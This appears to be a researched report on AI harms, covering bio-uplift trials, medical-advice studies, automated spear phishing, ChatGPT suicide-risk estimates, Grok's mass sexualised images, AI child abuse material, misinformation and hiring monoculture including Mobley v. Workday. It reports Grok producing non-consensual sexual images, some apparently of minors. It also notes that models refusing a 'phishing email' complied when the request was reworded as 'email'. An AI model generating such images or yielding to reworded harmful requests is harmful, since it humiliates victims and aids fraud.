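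Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

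Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group than in the other group.

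The main result is easy to overinterpret because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are consistent with no effect or a moderate one, but they make a very large effect unlikely for those models and users.

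The participants' experience helps explain the gap between o3's test scores and their results in the laboratory. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn from a video than from text. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, errors that novices would struggle to notice. Over the weeks, people with AI came to rate its help less highly, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

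AI made much more difference on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices using models of the same generation, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the accuracy with AI was about three and a half times the accuracy without it. This is still a large gain, and it suggests that a lack of hands-on skill is what holds beginners back.

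Two newer trials are somewhat reassuring, but neither is conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a randomised trial of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The trial involved 527 teams playing attackers and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Overall, the help that AI gave stayed below the study's threshold for concern, though it slightly exceeded the threshold for radiological weapons. The results were least worrying for biological weapons.

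In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI company Reflection compared novices who used its new Beam model to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with novices who used a rival model, Kimi K3. The report concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial was small, had no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result, so it only weakly supports such a broad conclusion. Its design is better suited to testing whether Beam adds anything to what Kimi K3 already offers.

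Laboratory evidence therefore still comes mainly from trials of beginners using models from mid-2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more, because they ask sharper questions and can judge the answers. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects. It also recommends developing safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. This seems right, because the harm would be so severe that even a small rise in its probability matters, although users can remove many safeguards from models they download.

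### Medical advice

There is a similar gap between the information a model can provide and what users get from it when people with no harmful intent ask a chatbot about a rash. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave about 1,300 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. The participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models from 2024, and a control group used whatever they would normally use.

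On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and they did no better than the control group at this or at choosing what to do. Some users left out details that the model needed, and others received a correct suggestion among several but didn't choose it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how so much accuracy can be lost. Suppose that a model is right 95% of the time when it has the full story, that users give it the full story 60% of the time, and that they follow the right suggestion 60% of the time. They will reach the right answer in about 34% of cases (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6). Raising the model's accuracy to 100% would add less than two percentage points, while getting users to give the full story 90% of the time would add about 17.

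A provider that tests only the model measures the first of these numbers. Bean and colleagues also tried using a second model to play the patient, and found that these simulations did not predict where real people would fail. This is a reason to doubt that automated trials can replace slower ones with real people.

The models in that study are now old, and the case for medical AI has become much stronger. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the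 system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

A system that generates its own questions partly solves the problem of patients who leave things out. But simulated cases don't reproduce the way real patients forget their medication, play down their drinking or ignore advice. The Microsoft result is strong evidence that AI could improve diagnosis when clinicians use it, but weaker evidence about what happens when a worried parent consults a general chatbot. MAI-DxO also has a definite purpose that a regulator could assess.

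### Protective uses

Generality also makes models useful for protection, and Anthropic gives this as a reason for continuing to release models that criminals can misuse. It argues that the abilities that made Claude useful to the spies also make it crucial for defence, and says its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse data from the case. Attackers and defenders sometimes even use the same product. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) reports that criminals have been breaking into networks in under three hours with Artex, one of a class of open-source tools that security teams use to test their own defences.

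The argument is strongest for software, where defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do, as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out, and a repaired flaw stays repaired. But defenders have to test and install each repair, while an attacker can start without anyone's approval. Anthropic also describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose agents noticed when security products detected its malicious software and rebuilt the software until it was no longer detected. Defence is slower still in biology, because vaccinating a population takes far longer than patching a server.

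The benefits and harms also tend to reach different people. A bank that uses AI to fix its own security flaws does little to protect a small online shop with no security staff, which an attacker can now target for about $50. In medicine, by contrast, the benefits and harms largely fall on the same patients, so a health service could in principle weigh one against the other.

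## Scale: cheap output, large audiences and speed

Scale adds to harm in three ways. When attempts become cheap, as with the $50 break-ins, wrongdoers make more of them. When hundreds of millions of people use one product, even a very rare failure affects many of them, without any wrongdoer. Harmful material can also spread quickly, before a company or regulator responds. In the formula for added harm, lower costs and wider reach mainly raise the number of occasions (N), while speed lowers the share of harm prevented or repaired (r).

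### Cheap attempts: phishing and fraud

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to the recipient, which works better but takes time. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that automates this work. The tool searches the web for information about a person, compiles a profile, and uses it to write and send an email.

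The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through university campuses and mailing lists. The participants expected targeted marketing emails and did not know that anyone would track their clicks. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

- One group received an ordinary phishing email, and 12% clicked the link.
- Another received an email by human experts offering research positions, and 54% clicked.
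- A third received personal emails that the AI tool wrote without help, and 54% clicked.
- The last received AI emails that a person could correct first, and 56% clicked.

When the researchers did the tool's job by hand for four people, they needed about 34 minutes per person. The tool did it for about four cents per person. At those rates, 10,000 personal emails would cost about $400 with the tool and take roughly 5,700 hours by hand, or nearly three years for one full-time employee.

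The cost of each attempt also affects which people are profitable to attack. Suppose a criminal values an hour of work at $20 and one email in 1,000 leads to a theft. At 34 minutes per email, the criminal needs to steal more than $11,000 from each victim to break even. At four cents per email, $40 is enough, so people with very little money become worth targeting.

This is an early result from 2024 models, with only about 25 people in each group, so the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. Participants had also told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which helped the tool find the right person. The 34-minute figure overstates the time saved in this experiment, because the human experts did not research each person. They wrote one email suited to students and researchers in general, and it did as well as the AI's.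 The tool should have a bigger advantage with a more varied group of targets, but Heiding and colleagues did not test this.

Safeguards did little to stop the researchers. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when asked for an "email". Models were more useful for detecting phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones, though 18 emails are too few to show how often such a filter would block legitimate mail.

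People who click on a phishing link do not necessarily lose money. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, but this figure comes from an economic model, not criminals' actual income. Real losses are hard to measure because researchers cannot ethically defraud people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gives this kind of concern as a reason for having people rate how suspicious emails looked. One group saw AI-written attacks, and another saw real ones from a database.

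The European Commission's press release *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) reports that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram were shown billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment. The Commission thinks Meta did not properly assess this tactic or do enough to detect the fake accounts behind the advertisements, though Meta can still contest the finding. Scammers could reach this audience long before they had language models, and the Commission did not measure how much money people lost or how many of the advertisements used AI. Its figures therefore show the size of the audience but not how much harm AI added.

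### Large audiences: rare events among hundreds of millions of users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week.

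The 1.2 million figure counts people who appear to be at risk, not people ChatGPT has harmed. Many people have suicidal thoughts, and some will mention them to a product this widely used. Some may get worse because of the reply, and others may call a crisis line because the chatbot suggested it. To estimate the added harm, researchers would need to know how often each outcome occurs and what these people would have done otherwise, such as confiding in a friend or telling nobody.

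The count is also uncertain. OpenAI compares its method to a medical test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is very accurate. Suppose 800,000 of the 800 million users are really at risk and the method finds 90% of them, or 720,000. If it also wrongly flags just 6 in every 10,000 of the other users, that adds about 480,000 people. The total is again 1.2 million, but two in five are false alarms, and the method has missed 80,000 people who needed help.

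OpenAI's test results are not enough to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people received a bad reply. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the company's automated graders found that the updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Because OpenAI chose those conversations for being hard, the 9% failure rate cannot be applied to ordinary use. OpenAI also estimated that its changes had cut undesirable replies in real use by 65%, but it did not publish the starting rate, so outsiders cannot work out how many remained.

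Even so, the error rate would have to be extremely low for the number of cases to be small. If only one in 1,000 of those people received a dangerous reply, 1,200 people a week would be affected. Improvements also reach a large audience quickly, since one update changes the replies that everyone receives, faster than any health service could retrain its staff. Monitoring has a drawback too, because finding users at risk means analysing some of the most private things people write.

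### Speed: the Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In late 2025, xAI introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people, without needing their consent, by typing a short instruction. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives "remove her clothes" as an example. Users could send the request to Grok's public account on X, which then posted the altered picture publicly.

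Interest in Grok's image generation rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok generated 311,762 images in the nine days before that date and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from it, about 14 times as many.

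Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether these were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that Musk had sued in 2023, drew a random sample. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined a separate set of images while the episode was still going on.

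| Source | Images examined | Result | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from about 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of women, men or children | 3.0 million in eleven days |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, published 5 January | 53% contained people in minimal clothing | None given |

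The estimates differ partly because the groups counted different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included anyone in underwear or swimwear, as well as people in sexual positions. Its definition covers even Musk's joke picture of himself, so its figure of three million does not measure how many people were humiliated or how many images were made without consent. The Times's 1.8 million is the safer figure for sexualised images of women, though it also does not show how many were made without consent.

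The Center for Countering Digital Hate also found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group scaled its results up to about 4.6 million images. Each sampled image therefore represents about 230, which gives roughly 23,000 sexualised images that appear to show children. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further error. AI Forensics reported that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, a higher share that includes non-sexual images.

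The company took more than a week to limit the feature. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that, by 3 January, Grok's own account had posted that there were "lapses in safeguards". X restricted image creation to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the volume. In the five days between the two dates, Grok would have produced about 2.4 million images at the average rate for the period, including about a million sexualised images of women if the Times's percentage held throughout.

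In mid-January, X announced that its Grok account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private. Existing images were also slow to come down, and 29% of the images of children in the sample were still online on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

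Sexual fakes are an old harm, but Grok produced them on a far larger scale and in a more public place. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest forums for them, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The numbers are only roughly comparable, because Grok's fakes were still pictures. People had to seek out that forum, whereas Grok's pictures appeared on a mainstream social network.

The images affect several fundamental rights, most obviously dignity and privacy. They also affect data protection, since a photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, and children's own right to protection. Equal treatment is at stake because 81% of the people in minimal clothing in AI Forensics' sample appeared to be women. Women who stop posting pictures of themselves also lose some of their freedom of expression. The right to an effective remedy gives little protection if the remedy arrives after the pictures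 have spread. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" on X on 5 January, when the picture of her was already public.

### The investigations and the EU ban

The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It considers itself one of the first regulators in the world to act, but its investigation began four days after X cut the number of images. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun inquiries by late January, and several countries banned Grok. The European Commission also opened an investigation of X and Grok that month, The Record reported.

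Neither the UK nor the EU case had produced a decision by early December 2026. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), on 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. It had not issued a provisional finding. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

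The EU case rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. If this is right, the provider had too few staff to protect its mass audience, and Vergnolle has a good case that the EU should enforce its existing law before adding more.

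EU lawmakers added a ban to the AI Act that covers AI-generated sexual or intimate content made without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. It took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban applies to systems built for this purpose and to systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). The second part matters most for general-purpose AI, because an image editor like Grok's has many legitimate uses. Reasonable measures include safe prompt design and abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

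The ban may not cover everything that happened on X. According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), it covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of the person in sexually explicit activity. Many of the images in the January estimates were fake pictures of women in bikinis, which arguably show neither.

*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the day the ban took effect, citing research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites together had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Enforcement has barely begun, so it is too early to judge the law, which carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.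 The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. This may achieve more than pursuing each site, since people can rebuild a site around a downloadable model.

### AI-generated child abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. Its *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of AI videos rose far more, from 13 to 3,440, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). If the two sets of figures are comparable, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600.

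Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, reports that 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of other videos. The difference may be partly because someone using a model can produce extreme scenes without access to a child.

Realistic AI material still appears in a very small share of the child sexual abuse reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, confirms. Its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts 491 such reports in 2025, up from 193. The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of all kinds that year, so fewer than two in every 1,000 involved this material. However, analysts can count only what they find, and people who generate such material on their own computers may never post it.

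Children in the UK are also reporting more fake sexual images of themselves. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives figures from Report Remove, a service that under-18s can ask for help with sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, so the rate more than doubled. Not all of these fakes involved AI, and greater awareness of the service may account for some of the rise.

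### Whether more false content means more false belief

Because AI makes text and images cheap to produce, many people also expected a flood of misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation Reloaded?*, argue that this fear is overblown because people's attention, more than the supply of falsehoods, limits the effect of misinformation. The internet already held far more false content than anyone could read. Most people see little of it, and the small minority who see a lot tend to seek it out.

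Suppose someone reads 50 posts a day, one of them false. If the number of false posts on the internet doubles, this person still reads 50. They may still see only one false post if they mostly follow sources they know, but about two if a platform chooses posts more or less at random. The argument that more false content has little effect on what people see therefore depends on how people and platforms choose posts, and it is weaker where a platform promotes whatever attracts a reaction.

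Evidence from the 2024 elections largely supported Simon and colleagues. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections and found no intent to deceive in about half of them. They also judged that people could have made similar deceptive content cheaply without AI. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, fact-checkers miss some content, and video generators have improved greatly since then. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with predictions that a flood of AI content would overwhelm voters.

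People's limited attention is less of an obstacle when someone can buy an audience or already has one. Scammers on Facebook pay to reach people and need only a few to believe them. A chatbot that argues with a user already has that user's attention, so its persuasive power should be assessed separately from the volume of content online.

The argument does not apply to sexual images, because they harm people even when nobody believes they are real. Everyone on X could see that Grok had made the pictures, and the women in them were humiliated anyway. In the European Parliament press release *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers who negotiated the ban, described the purpose of nudification apps as "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people. A larger audience makes the harm worse, but making the image already violates the person's dignity and control over their own likeness.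 If a teenager finds out that a classmate has made such a picture of them, the harm is not reduced because millions of other pictures compete with it for attention.

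## Shared models: when many services fail in the same way

Training a leading AI model costs more than most companies can afford, while using one through its provider costs little. Most companies that sell AI products therefore build them on another company's model, as with the homework tutor described earlier. Their customers also often buy from the same few vendors. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of HireVue, a hiring vendor that had 700 companies as customers in 2021, including over 30% of the hundred largest in the United States.

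Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Buying from different vendors only partly avoids the problem, because their models can still make the same mistakes. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) points out that most leading models learn from much of the same public web text, and that developers often fine-tune them on the same freely available examples.

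Monoculture can cause two different harms. One person may meet the same error everywhere, as when every employer's software ranks a job applicant too low. Or many services may fail at the same moment, as in the earlier example of 1,000 clinics that share one model. The first harm can continue for years without anyone noticing, whereas the second is usually obvious within minutes.

### Ten employers and one applicant

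Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and 10,240 people apply to all ten.

| Employers sharing one screening tool | Chance that all ten reject an applicant | People rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1/2)¹⁰ = 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| Six | 1/2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1 in 32 | 320 |
| All ten | 1 in 2 | 5,120 |

In the second row, the six employers that share a tool effectively make one decision, while the other four decide independently. Each employer's rejection rate stays the same, so an inspector who checked the employers one at a time would find nothing unusual. The total number of interviews is 51,200 in every row, but in the last row half of the applicants get ten interviews each and the other half get none.

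Real employers never decide independently, even without software. They often want the same skills, and recruiters may share the same prejudices. Bommasani and colleagues therefore propose a measure that compares what happens with what independence would predict:

homogenisation = observed rate of failure everywhere ÷ expected rate of failure everywhere

The expected rate is the product of the decision-makers' individual failure rates. A result of 1 means that people fail everywhere about as often as they would by chance. In the example above, the result is 32 when six employers share a tool and 512 when all ten do.

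The measure can reveal a problem in systems that look excellent on average. If two systems each misjudge 1% of people and their errors are independent, both should misjudge the same person in 1 case out of 10,000. If both misjudge 1 person in 200 instead, the ratio is 50, and half of each system's errors fall on the same small group. But a high ratio can involve very few people, so it is best read alongside the number of people affected.

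When Bommasani and colleagues tried the measure on three standard fairness datasets, they found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same individuals more often. Results for systems built on the same general-purpose model were mixed, which surprised them. The results depended heavily on how developers adapted the model. Adding a small trained layer on top of an unchanged model led to more uniform failures than fine-tuning the model itself. The models they tested are tiny by today's standards, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that two products will necessarily behave alike because they share an underlying model.

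### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at whether having many models to choose from gives real variety. They compared several hundred language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, focusing on questions that both models in a pair got wrong. If models picked wrong answers at random, they would seldom pick the same one.

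| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, if random | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were similar in size. Accurate models also agreed more with one another, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although neither company had publicly described a connection between the two.

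Random guessing sets a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Accurate models may also agree on a "wrong" answer because the answer key is mistaken. Both explanations probably account for part of the agreement, but they would matter less to a rejected applicant, who needs some employer's model to reach a different decision regardless of why the models agree.

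Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. If all the firms had used the same model for the same job, 75% would have got none. Using different models therefore shut out far fewer applicants than using a single model, but far more than independent choices would have. Some of the excluded 20% were presumably poor candidates whom a careful recruiter would also have turned down.

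Bone and colleagues tried to separate good reasons for models to agree from bad ones. They tested ten open-weight models from ten companies, each in two versions, the base model after broad training and the finished model after post-training. The models chose between two invented job candidates, with profiles based on real labour-market data for 76 occupations. The researchers then changed the name and graduation date on one profile to suggest a different race, gender or age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked that candidate less than half the time.

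Exclusion rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the finished ones. If each of the ten models' decisions had been a coin toss, it would have been about 1%. Most of the increase came from the finished models agreeing more about skills and experience, which is roughly what employers want from them. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less likely to choose older candidates, and the average drop across all ten was 3.6 percentage points. The finished models excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones.

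The 5.6-point difference between the age groups is the clearest sign of harm in this study, because the older and younger candidates had the same qualifications. Explaining such a bias means looking at training data, but monoculture makes it worse because an older applicant can no longer escape it by applying elsewhere. In an earlier study of human recruiters that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias, so many employers were much fairer than the worst. However, Bone and colleagues used fairly small models and short structured profiles instead of full CVs, so their results may not carry over to the products employers buy.

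### How a better tool can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a more accurate hiring tool does not always benefit the employers who use it. In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

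If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second always gets the second name on the list. If both use recruiters, the second firm often gets its own first choice, because the recruiters may disagree about who is best. When they disagree, the second firm's first choice is better on average than the second name on an equally accurate list, under the conditions Kleinberg and Raghavan set out. An algorithm that is only slightly more accurate than the recruiters may therefore not make up for the loss of a second opinion.

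Invented numbers make the trap easier to see. Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under one of the paper's ranking models, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order, a firm's average hire is worth:

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
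|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm is better off with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it and end up with 61.8, although they would have had 62.1 if both had kept their recruiters.

The loss here is only about 0.5%. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, it is about 4% in one case and 0.2% in another with three firms. The effect disappears under a different standard ranking model, and an algorithm that is much more accurate than the recruiters improves hiring even if every firm uses it. The theorem is important mainly because it shows that testing a tool at one firm cannot establish that hiring will improve when every firm adopts it.

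In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved that when firms choose their own sources of advice, the total quality of their hires is at least half of the best they could have achieved, however many firms there are. They call the result reassuring, which is fair for a worst case, but losing half the value would still be a substantial loss. (This Kleinberg is Robert; the 2021 paper is by Jon.)

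The proof also assumes that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A tool that consistently ranks good older applicants below weaker young ones, the kind of bias that worries people most, breaks this assumption. The guarantee weakens as the violation grows, and in extreme cases the loss has no limit.

### Applicants who gain

The ten-employer calculation and the 20% figure both leave out what happens after the interviews. If ten employers all make offers to the same person, that person will turn down nine of them, and those nine will have to look further down their lists. The number of people who find work depends mostly on the number of jobs, so someone screened out at first may still find work.

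Kim and colleagues simulated this with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each with one vacancy. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model than when they used different ones. Popular applicants received several offers and could choose among them. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people with time to send many applications. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model.

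These benefits are real, but the simulation measured how much applicants liked their jobs only among those who got one. Half of the applicants remained unemployed, and the measure does not capture whether they were the same people each time. Someone whom every model ranks near the bottom gains nothing when others have a better choice. The simulation also assumes that employers keep hiring until they fill their vacancies. A similar assumption is less plausible for a bank, which can lend less.

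Among the language-model markets, firms got the best results when they used each company's latest model, even though these models made more similar errors than a random selection did. Accuracy mattered more than variety in that comparison, so a rule that pushed employers towards weaker tools for the sake of diversity could leave them with worse hires.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known legal test of shared hiring software is a US case against Workday, whose products are used by more than 11,500 organisations. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. According to a May 2025 order of the federal court for the Northern District of California, Mobley claims that he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies using Workday's platform and was rejected every time.

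The first dispute was whether anyone could sue Workday for this, since it is not the employer. In July 2024, the court let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday might be an "agent" of the employers. According to the law firm Akin Gump, the court found it plausible that employers had handed over to Workday their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates.

On 16 May 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to pursue the age claim together. They argue that the software has a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Lin held that this question was "susceptible to common proof" (MLex, *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status*, 2025). Because the applicants allegedly faced the same system, the same evidence might settle the question for all of them. The law firm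 DWT (2025) notes that the standard at this stage is low and that courts look more closely once the two sides have exchanged evidence.

On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's employment law, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The same order let one applicant pursue a claim of discrimination over asthma and past cancer but dismissed other parts of the case, HR Dive reports. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

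Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the latest filings, dated 10 November 2026. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes that Workday says could include millions of applicants. Workday has asked Lin to refuse those classes and break up the age group. It argues that employers make the decisions and that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that the three disputed features were built by two companies and trained on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them separately.

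In effect, Workday denies that there is a monoculture. Bommasani and colleagues found that adaptation can make products on a shared base behave differently, which gives the argument some support, but only evidence about these particular tools can settle it. Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence either way, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. Comparing rejection rates by age would be more useful, but the data the parties have exchanged do not include applicants' ages.

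Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Even a finding against Workday would not settle how general-purpose models behave in hiring, because the disputed features do narrower tasks, such as matching a CV to a vacancy.

The case also illustrates a good argument for shared tools. One vendor's software is easier to examine than the habits of thousands of recruiters, and a single correction can reach every customer. But outsiders need access to benefit from this. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results. An audit of one employer or tool also cannot detect that the same people are being rejected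 everywhere. Bone and colleagues recommend that regulators run a standard test across many firms and compare the results.

### Many services failing at once

Outages are the simplest form of simultaneous failure. On 10 June 2025, a fault at OpenAI disrupted ChatGPT for hours, along with other companies' products that relied on OpenAI's models. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both ChatGPT and its competitor Claude unreachable for many users. Cloudflare traced the problem to a configuration file that had grown too large.

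A business with a backup model could have kept working during the June outage. In November the same plan might have failed, because two unrelated models depended on the same company to reach their users. Both outages ended within a day, and the harm depended on what people were using the models for. A hospital that had stopped training staff to work without the system could not wait until the evening, as a student could.

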